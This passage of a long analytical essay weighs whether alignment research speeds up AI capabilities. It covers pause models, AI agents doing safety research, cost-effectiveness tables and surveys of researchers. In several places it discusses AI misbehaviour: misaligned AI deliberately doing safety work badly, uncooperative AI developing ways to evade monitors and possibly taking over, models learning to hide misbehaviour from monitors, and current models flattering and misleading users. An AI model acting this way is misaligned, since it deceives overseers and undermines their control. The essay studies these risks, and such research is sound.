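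But developers might catch up much earlier than that. If the public would have learned what language models could do from GPT-4, a few months after ChatGPT's release, much of the catching up would have happened while systems were still weak. Making up half a month then loses half a unit, and withholding the method still gains half a unit overall.

Conjecture replies that there is no clear difference between closing an overhang and discovering new capabilities. Once the step-by-step reasoning known to AI Dungeon users became public, laboratories began training models to do it, and the models became considerably more capable. Conjecture thinks progress had been much slower because few people knew about the technique for years. It also objects that nobody can tell which capabilities are safe in which model. GPT-5 might be harmless on its own but dangerous when combined with several other techniques,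 so getting as much as possible out of every model is risky.

Much of this disagreement is about what a withheld method would have led to. Suppose a method gives a one-off gain of six months of progress, and everyone withholds it for three years. Capabilities stay six months behind until the method is released, then catch up. If dangerous AI was more than three years away, it still arrives on the same date. Christiano's argument fits this case well. But if developers who learn of the method early build other methods on it, as they did with step-by-step reasoning, withholding it delays dangerous AI, because they can't make up all the lost progress at once when it is released. Conjecture's example is good evidence that this happens, though not that it happens with every method.

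In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan calculates how much of a delay unused chips could cancel, using the 18-month takeoff scenario from Gan's work on compute allocation. If the laboratory pauses for 12 months at the start and then resumes with all the chips it has accumulated, it finishes 5.2 months late. This makes up 57 percent of the delay, which happens to fall within Christiano's later guess of half to two-thirds. By Gan's formula, a pause that starts in month 10 delays the finish by about 8.5 months.

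In Gan's scenario this catching up helps. Even if safety research achieves nothing, the early pause lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, because the laboratory spends less time at the most dangerous levels of capability. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the probability, because the laboratory has to wait with a more dangerous model. These results depend on Gan's assumption that a gain in capability is equally dangerous whether it takes a week or a year. People who worry about overhangs believe sudden gains are more dangerous, and Gan acknowledges that an early pause could add risk if they are right.

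### Safety research by AI systems

By 2026, AI systems were doing some safety research with little human help. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) presented an agent that retrained language models to reduce faults such as political bias and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision, and found that the agents did better than human researchers. This problem matters because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

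The broadest test came in August, when Chen, Wen and Kirchner (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, 2026) gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude ten faults to fix, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. The agents proposed training methods and data, tested the results and tried again. They had to improve several safety scores at once while largely preserving the model's general capability.

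The agents found methods that improved the target scores for all ten faults. The best methods also improved scores on a benchmark the researchers had held back, and in Petri, an open-source tool that tests a model in long simulated conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour. These methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had practised on.

On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20 percent. Starting from human ideas did not improve the agents' results. But the agents reached 85 percent through repeated testing, so part of their advantage may come from the number of attempts rather than the quality of their ideas.

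The main limitation is that all the chosen faults already had public benchmarks, so the agents knew what to fix and could score every attempt. Nobody has a comparable score for whether a very capable system is hiding its aims, since a system that hides them might behave perfectly in every test. The step to a model 4.7 times larger is also small compared with the step from today's systems to superhuman ones. Chen and colleagues therefore conclude only that automating research on well-understood failures may soon be practical.

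Their results are good evidence that better AI can raise the safety pace, but they don't show that it raises it by a larger percentage than the capability pace, which would make acceleration less harmful. An agent that can improve a deception score by trying out training data can probably improve a coding score in the same way. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) notes that AI models already help to develop their successors and asks whether they can help alignment researchers as much.

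### Which research speeds up first

One forecaster tried to answer that question by estimating which areas of AI research would be the first to go ten times faster because of AI. The forecaster rated five safety areas and five capability areas from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher ratings for work that AI could speed up more easily. The table shows the weighted averages.

| Safety area | Score | Capability area | Score |
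|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | 5.93 | Software that lets models act as agents | 7.35 |
| Limiting the harm a misaligned model can do | 5.78 | Cheaper training and use of models | 7.09 |
| Interpretability | 5.53 | Producing and selecting training data | 6.22 |
| Supervising systems more capable than people | 4.76 | Training after the first round | 6.21 |
| Alignment theory | 4.04 | Better methods for the first round of training | 5.37 |
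| Average | 5.21 | Average | 6.45 |

The forecaster concluded that most capability areas will speed up before most safety areas. The exception is the first round of training, where progress depends so heavily on compute that extra researchers, human or AI, would help less.

The two factors with the most weight nearly cancel out. Capability researchers can tell more easily whether an idea has worked, and their areas average 7.5 on this factor against 3.4 for safety. But safety research needs more labour and less compute, so its areas average 8.1 on that factor against 4.5 for capabilities. Wen and colleagues also say that alignment is short of labour, with far more promising directions than researchers to pursue them. Most of the remaining difference comes from three factors: safety research needs more original insight, AI companies have less financial reason to automate it, and a misaligned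 AI might deliberately do it badly. The labour factor would need more than twice its weight for the safety average to match the capabilities average.

The scores only give an order, so the gap between the two averages could mean a few weeks or several years. They combine one person's judgments with ratings from three AI chatbots, after about a week of work. A commenter objected that capability research will become harder to test as AI improves. Once a system can do most tasks that take a week, checking whether a new version is better may take weeks, while many safety experiments will still need only short tasks. Safety researchers can also make their results easier to check by building better benchmarks, which made Chen and colleagues' experiment possible.

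If the forecast is right, the period in between could be very bad for safety. Suppose strong systems make each month of safety research five times as productive, but AI has already made capability research ten times faster. Safety researchers then have a tenth of the time with each new system and learn half as much from it as they would have without either change.

### When safety research improves with capability

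The regulator in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* doesn't know how productive safety research is, but it wants to guarantee that the hazard will never exceed about 5 percent a month and that no capability will arrive more than 12 months late. Without any safety research, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times that ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it nearly six times. If the laboratory spends all its compute on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months at the productivity that Gan fits to the scenario, and the whole reduction takes about 17 months. Only 30 months are available, so no policy can meet both guarantees if productivity is below 57 percent of the fitted value.

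Gan then considers a case in which productivity triples between the first system and the last. The minimum starting productivity falls from 57 to 22 percent of the fitted value. This limit is very generous because it treats every month as if researchers already had the final system. A laboratory that spends the first year entirely on safety and then develops at the usual speed benefits much less. Its minimum falls only from 69 to 64 percent, because it spends that year learning from the weakest system.

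Gan models a 12-month pause during which the laboratory moves its capability compute to safety research. The best time to start the pause is the very beginning, even when the productivity of safety research triples, and the pause cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 15 percent. By Gan's figures, an early pause removes almost 90 percent of later hazard even without the rise in productivity, so a more productive pause could remove little more. Waiting also leaves the laboratory with less protection in the meantime.

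Delaying the pause helps noticeably only if early lessons also stop applying to later systems. If half of the knowledge is lost over the takeoff and productivity triples, the best time to start the pause is month 9.2. The probability of catastrophe is then 27 percent, versus 30 percent with an immediate pause. How well knowledge carries over therefore matters at least as much as how quickly stronger systems produce it.

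Rising productivity makes a much larger difference to rules that slow development near the end. The table shows by how many percentage points four rules lower the probability of catastrophe. Gan adjusts each rule to use 12 months of delay, and adjusts the hazards so that the starting probability is 75 percent in both columns.

| Rule | Constant productivity | Productivity triples |
|---|---|---|
| Pause, with the freed compute going to safety | 54.8 | 55.3 |
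| Minimum compute shares for customers and safety | 58.6 | 63.2 |
| Slow down whenever hazard reaches a ceiling | 10.5 | 65.0 |
| Use only older models for AI research | 6.8 | 18.9 |

The ceiling holds the laboratory back when its systems are most dangerous. If researchers learn slowly at that stage, the laboratory spends many months close to the ceiling and state hazard builds up. If they learn quickly, they soon make it safe to continue. Strong feedback from capabilities to safety research therefore makes time in the final stage more valuable, so a safety project that shortens that stage does more damage than it would if productivity were constant. The tripling is only an illustration. Gan cites Amodei's view that safety researchers are much more productive now that they can work with current models, but adds that this gives regulators no number to rely on.

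### A race between monitoring and evasion

EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, published a model in 2026 in which AI systems help build and supervise their successors. It divides their labour into cooperative work, which improves oversight, and uncooperative work, which makes later systems harder to oversee. Cooperative systems accidentally produce some uncooperative successors.

People and cooperative AI build up a stock *m* of ways to detect and fix misbehaviour. A stock *e* of ways for misbehaviour to escape notice also grows, partly because uncooperative AI works on evasion and partly because larger and more automated systems are harder to inspect. Developers can detect a fraction *m*/(*m* + *e*) of the misbehaviour. In EleutherAI's central case, they detect half of it at first, and uncooperative work rises from 5 percent of AI labour to about 25 percent. Tripling monitoring effort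 relative to AI development as a whole would keep that share below 10 percent.

The feedback in EleutherAI's model is so strong that acceleration by itself does no harm. The model measures time in doublings of AI labour instead of months, and assumes that monitoring, evasion and the replacement of old systems all keep pace with those doublings. If AI labour grows twice as fast, everything happens in half the time and the outcome is the same. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not assume that safety work speeds up at the same rate, so they expect faster development to leave less safety knowledge at each level of capability.

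EleutherAI's assumption is reasonable for work that AI systems do themselves but doubtful for work that depends on people. If engineers need a fixed number of weeks to fix a known fault, faster growth means they fix fewer faults per doubling. In EleutherAI's central case, a drop in the rate of fixes below its starting value is enough to turn a high but stable level of uncooperative work into a complete takeover.

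## Which alignment research still pays once acceleration is counted

Alignment research ranges from training chatbots to proving theorems about rational agents, and some of it speeds up AI far more than the rest. The table compares four kinds of research by safety benefit, spillover and replaceability. The entries are rough judgments, because nobody has measured all three factors for any of the four kinds.

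| Kind of research | Safety benefit | Spillover | Would others soon do it anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training methods such as RLHF | Clear for today's faults, unknown for much more capable systems | Large if developers adopt the method widely | Mostly yes |
| Interpretability | Might reveal hidden aims, but unproven on dangerous systems | Usually small, with occasional help to model designers | Partly |
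| Evaluations and benchmarks | Depends on whether developers act on the results | Small to moderate | Yes for tests of usefulness, less so for tests of danger |
| Theory | Possibly very large, possibly none | Usually very small | Mostly no |

For training methods, the most important unknown is how much of what researchers learn will still apply to dangerous systems. The other two columns partly offset each other, because developers would soon have found a method they badly want anyway. AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* argues that the leading laboratories use RLHF because they can't compete without it, and lists ten examples of alignment techniques that improved performance. In one, feedback on each step of a model's reasoning made it better at mathematics.

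AE Studio does alignment research and wants governments to fund more of it, so it presents these gains as a selling point, though each is also a spillover. Some of the examples are hard to distinguish from ordinary capability research, such as having a model generate, combine and refine candidate plans until it finds a good one. The list is therefore weak evidence about typical alignment work, but it suggests that companies would fund many of these methods themselves.

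Interpretability has a better balance between safety benefit and acceleration. The one example on AE Studio's list that uses it steers a model's answers with features found inside the network, which gives developers somewhat finer control. The main danger is a rare discovery that helps capability researchers a lot. A five-year programme that adds 1 percent to safety work breaks even at about six days of acceleration if the safety pace triples. A 5 percent chance of a discovery that saves capability researchers four months amounts to about six days of expected acceleration, so it would cancel the programme's benefit. H3's designers borrowed an exercise from interpretability, but it probably saved much less than four months.

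Evaluations are valuable if they change what a developer does. If a test result leads a company to hold back a dangerous system for a month, the test could easily be worth more than years of other safety work. But a test brings the danger forward if it wrongly reassures the company. Benchmarks can also help capability researchers by giving them a score to improve, just as public benchmarks helped Chen and colleagues' agents to fix alignment faults. Work on stopping models from recognising when they are being tested seems to have few such side effects.

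Theory is the kind of alignment research that others are least likely to do if safety researchers don't. A theorem about how agents behave might apply to many kinds of AI, and anyone can use it for free, so companies have little reason to fund the work. Theory usually speeds up capabilities so little that almost any safety benefit would justify it. But nobody knows whether a given theory will apply to the systems people actually build, or whether theorists will finish it in time.

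### Where a training-method programme turns negative

Suppose a team spends five years developing a new way to train models. The table shows the net value of its work, measured in days of the whole safety field's output at today's pace. It covers accelerations from 3 days, close to Christiano's guess for the effect of his own years at OpenAI, to 28 days, his upper figure for the release of ChatGPT.

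The benefits in the first column are assumptions, not estimates. In a field of 330 researchers, 0.5 percent is the work of fewer than two average researchers, and 5 percent is the work of 16 or 17. As before, the pace of safety research triples by the time dangerous AI arrives, so each day lost then is equivalent to three days of work at today's pace.

| Assumed addition to safety work | 3 days sooner | 7 days sooner | 14 days sooner | 28 days sooner | Negative beyond |
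|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0 | −12 | −33 | −75 | 3 days |
| 1% | +9 | −3 | −24 | −66 | 6 days |
| 2% | +28 | +16 | −5 | −47 | 12 days |
| 5% | +82 | +70 | +49 | +7 | 30 days |

If the acceleration is only a few days, a programme of ordinary size can make up for it. At four weeks, the programme has to add at least 4.6 percent to the world's safety work, which few teams could do. Habryka's figure of 8 to 16 weeks for ChatGPT would require 9 to 18 percent. If the pace of safety work stays constant, or if the lost days come early, while the field is still small, four weeks of acceleration requires only 1.5 percent.

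These figures should leave out work that others would do anyway and lessons that won't apply to dangerous systems. If only a tenth of what the team learns will apply to those systems, a programme that seems to fit the bottom row belongs in the top one.

The table leaves out what governments and others could have done with the lost time. Two researchers separately guessed how well the future would go if AI fully automated AI research in 2027, 2035 or 2045, assuming AI does not take over. One thought the future would go 29 percent better with a 2035 arrival than with a 2027 one, and the other thought 54 percent better, mainly because a very early arrival makes extreme concentration of power more likely. If that difference is spread evenly over the eight years, each lost month lowers the future's value by 0.3 to 0.6 percent.

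But both researchers thought 2045 would be worse than 2035, mainly because they expected authoritarian governments such as China's to have more influence by then. If they are right, bringing a very late arrival forward would do some good. They call the figures a rough calculation with overly strong assumptions, so the figures are better evidence that losing a month can be beneficial than of the size of the effect.

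### When alignment is nearly certain to succeed or fail

A project that easily passes the break-even test may still do harm if it has almost no chance of changing the outcome. One essay considers what happens if safety is all or nothing, so that an AI either avoids catastrophe or doesn't. Extra research then matters most when success is in doubt, because a small addition makes no difference if researchers have done far too little or already more than enough.

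Suppose a project multiplies the odds of success by 1.05 but also makes dangerous capabilities arrive sooner, when governments are less prepared, which lowers the chance of a good outcome by 0.3 percentage points. If the chance of success was 50 percent, the project raises it by 1.2 points and is well worth doing. If the chance was 2 percent or 98 percent, the project raises it by only 0.1 points and does more harm than good. At 98 percent, nearly all of that harm has to come from something other than misalignment, such as war or misuse, because so little misalignment risk is left.

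The essay is mainly about safety research that leads someone to deploy an unsafe AI sooner, or to deploy one they would otherwise have held back. Nobody can make money from a cleaning robot that occasionally kills babies. Safety research can fix the robot and make it profitable without making its much more capable successor safe. The company then has good reason to expect the successor to be safe too, especially if there have been no major accidents. Its managers may also accept more risk than they should, because they don't count everyone who would lose their life or freedom.

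On this account, research on current models does the most harm when four things are true:

- Alignment is very hard.
- The people deciding whether to deploy an AI don't realise this.
- Safety is all or nothing.
- The solution requires new ideas about agency and decision-making that the research doesn't provide.

Alignment research does the most good when the problem is fairly easy, existing methods can solve it, and the work adds little to what AI can do. If failures are a matter of degree, extra safety research is more likely to help even when it doesn't fully solve the problem, because a better-aligned system does less damage.

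Theoretical work might also do harm by supplying the last step that makes systems just short of AGI profitable, while leaving AGI itself unsafe. According to the essay, this could be worse than the bad scenario for research on current models, because companies would probably not have done the theoretical work themselves. Practical work that companies would have done anyway also has a downside, since it frees them to spend more on capabilities.

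The essay still favours continuing safety research while its value is uncertain, on the grounds that a research programme is easier to stop than to start. A reader objected that stopping can be very hard once people earn their living from the work, especially if they are the only ones qualified to judge it. The reader is probably right about established programmes, which makes it more important to look for spillover before a programme grows.

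### Four rules for choosing projects

Hendrycks and Mazeika's rule is to favour work that improves safety relative to general capability. It is the easiest rule to apply, because researchers can measure both effects on a model before they publish. But it can reject good projects because it ignores how soon someone else would have done the same work. Suppose a project speeds up capability research by 2 percent and safety research by 1 percent. A rival would have published the capability part a month later, but nobody else would have done the safety part for three years. The project then brings dangerous AI forward by less than a day and adds 11 days of safety work.

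Bad projects can also pass the rule. A monitoring tool may detect deception without making a model any more capable, but a company may then release a system it would otherwise have held back, even though the tool can't make that system safe.

Soares's rule is to protect research whose steps must be done one after another. This would be a mistake if that research can be finished well before dangerous AI arrives. If the longest chain of steps takes eight years and dangerous AI is fifteen years away, having a month less does not stop anyone from finishing. A safety method that makes dangerous AI arrive a month sooner could still be worth having.

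A third approach is to withhold results that might speed up capability research, as MIRI did from 2018. At the end of 2020, MIRI announced that the main research it had begun in 2017 had largely failed, and in 2024 it prioritized policy and public communication. The secrecy probably prevented little acceleration, since ideas that did not work for MIRI were unlikely to greatly improve anyone else's AI. Outsiders can't check this, because they haven't seen most of the research.

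The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra thought that some safety researchers, including those at MIRI, had been too secretive. A commenter on *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made* agreed, and suggested that MIRI may have overrated its own ideas about capabilities because its plan required it to reach the frontier of AI research with much safer designs. Any group that decides alone what to withhold could make the same mistake, because secrecy keeps outsiders from correcting it.

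Withholding a result is the wrong choice when other developers need it to avoid a danger. Suppose a team discovers that a common training method teaches models to hide misbehaviour from the people monitoring them. Explaining the discovery would also reveal a trick that brings dangerous AI forward by a day. If the team keeps quiet, it avoids that one-day acceleration, but other developers who use the method will keep training models to hide misbehaviour.

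The fourth approach is nearly the opposite of the third. In 2026, Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny proposed deliberately speeding up the development of capabilities that AI systems need for alignment research, such as reasoning about messy conceptual questions. They want AI to be able to take over safety work before it reaches more dangerous levels, partly because they think it is safer to hand the work to a less capable system. They would prefer not to bring those levels forward, but accept that some general acceleration may be unavoidable.

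Wei Dai, who writes about AI risk, has suggested improving AI systems' strategic judgment, in the hope that they would recognise the danger of improving themselves too quickly and help people arrange a pause. He warns that this could backfire if the systems are misaligned, because better judgment would also help them take over.

One critic of these proposals replies that the same weaknesses limit AI systems in both alignment and capability research. The systems are unreliable at any task where nobody can check the answer, so fixing this would help capability researchers too. The benefits of narrow training may also spread. Models trained on logic puzzles got better at unrelated mathematics, and step-by-step prompting led to reasoning models. An earlier project to build software for alignment researchers, described in *Results from a survey on tool use and workflows in alignment*, also named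 use by capability researchers as a central danger.

The critic also doubts that a lack of conceptual ability will be what holds alignment research back. Larger models may acquire that ability anyway, but people can't hand over safety research to a system they don't trust, and current models still flatter and mislead their users. If better reasoning made safety research 30 percent faster and capability research 10 percent faster, the proposal would easily pass the break-even test. But safety researchers might have to check everything the system produces, while capability researchers can run its code to see whether it works. If checking cut the safety gain to 5 percent and the capability gain stayed at 10 percent, the proposal would do harm.

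Some people defend the proposal by saying that outsiders are unlikely to speed up an industry that already spends billions on capabilities. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the same outsiders can easily improve the reasoning that safety research needs. If that reasoning overlaps with the reasoning behind capabilities, outsiders who can easily improve one could probably speed up the other. The critic is not confident that the proposal would do net harm, but thinks direct work on alignment offers a similar benefit at less risk. This seems right while the main obstacle is showing that near-human systems are trustworthy. The proposal would be stronger if researchers could already do that.

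All four rules require an estimate of what others would have done and who will use the result. The first is the best starting point because researchers can test it. Withholding makes sense for the occasional result that fails the first rule badly and that other safety researchers don't need.

### What alignment researchers say

Most alignment researchers do not seem to think they should avoid all work that might advance capabilities. The main evidence comes from Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, which reports answers from about 125 people, nearly all of whom the company AE Studio recruited through posts on LessWrong. They rated two statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree":

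- "Alignment research that has some probability of also advancing capabilities should not be done."
- "Advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals."

Respondents generally disagreed with both, although they had expected other alignment researchers to see the two kinds of work as incompatible. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a longer account of the results, reports that more than 60 percent supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. Berg and colleagues attribute this to a belief among researchers that capabilities are advancing so fast that alignment work is unlikely to add much.

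The wording allows a simpler explanation. Almost any research has "some probability" of advancing capabilities, so even a cautious researcher could reject the first statement. Someone who would drop a project likely to bring AGI forward by a month might give the same answer as someone who never thinks about spillover. Two respondents told AE Studio that the questions were unclear. Respondents were also most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability, so many may have been thinking of research with little spillover.

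The sample may not be typical either. One person who quit the survey partway through expected it to attract junior people with more spare time. AE Studio replied that about 80 percent of the respondents had funding for their alignment work and about 75 percent had been doing it for more than a year. The survey also ran in early 2024, before AI agents could carry out alignment experiments largely on their own.

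Longer interviews suggest more disagreement than the survey does. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on conversations with 17 experts, found the field more divided on many important questions than outsiders might think. One interviewee, Adam Gleave, said the AI safety community had quite possibly been harmful for the world. His remark covers everything the community has done, including its support for leading AI companies, not just alignment research.

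### Cost-effectiveness models that allow for harm

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares charitable causes, has built a cost-effectiveness model in which an AI safety project can raise the risk of extinction as well as lower it. The default settings give a misalignment project costing billions of dollars a 97.3 percent chance of having no effect. If the project backfires, the increase in risk is 30 percent as large as the reduction from a success.

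In the model, a backfire does much less harm than a success does good, so the project has a negative expected value only if it backfires in more than 77 percent of the cases where it has any effect. If the harm and the good were equal in size, the threshold would be 50 percent.

These settings are placeholders that users can change. They are not based on an estimate of how many days a project would bring dangerous AI forward, so they can't show whether acceleration outweighs the benefit of alignment research. A user could base them on such an estimate by working out how much each lost day raises the risk, but this would require the same uncertain figures as the calculation for a training-method programme.

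In the comments on *Rethink Priorities’ Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model*, a reader asked why the large project was more likely to fail than a small one, since they expected more money to make both success and backfire more likely. In reply, someone agreed that a few billion dollars would probably have some effect, even if not the intended one, and thought the model should perhaps give the large project a higher chance of having an effect but a lower chance of that effect being good. This fits the investment channel, which matters more for large projects.

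The results also depend on how much a donor dislikes causing harm. Another user looked at estimates for reducing extinction risk under several ways of giving extra weight to bad outcomes. Nearly all the estimates were negative, so the user concluded that donors should focus more on finding out whether a project helps or harms.
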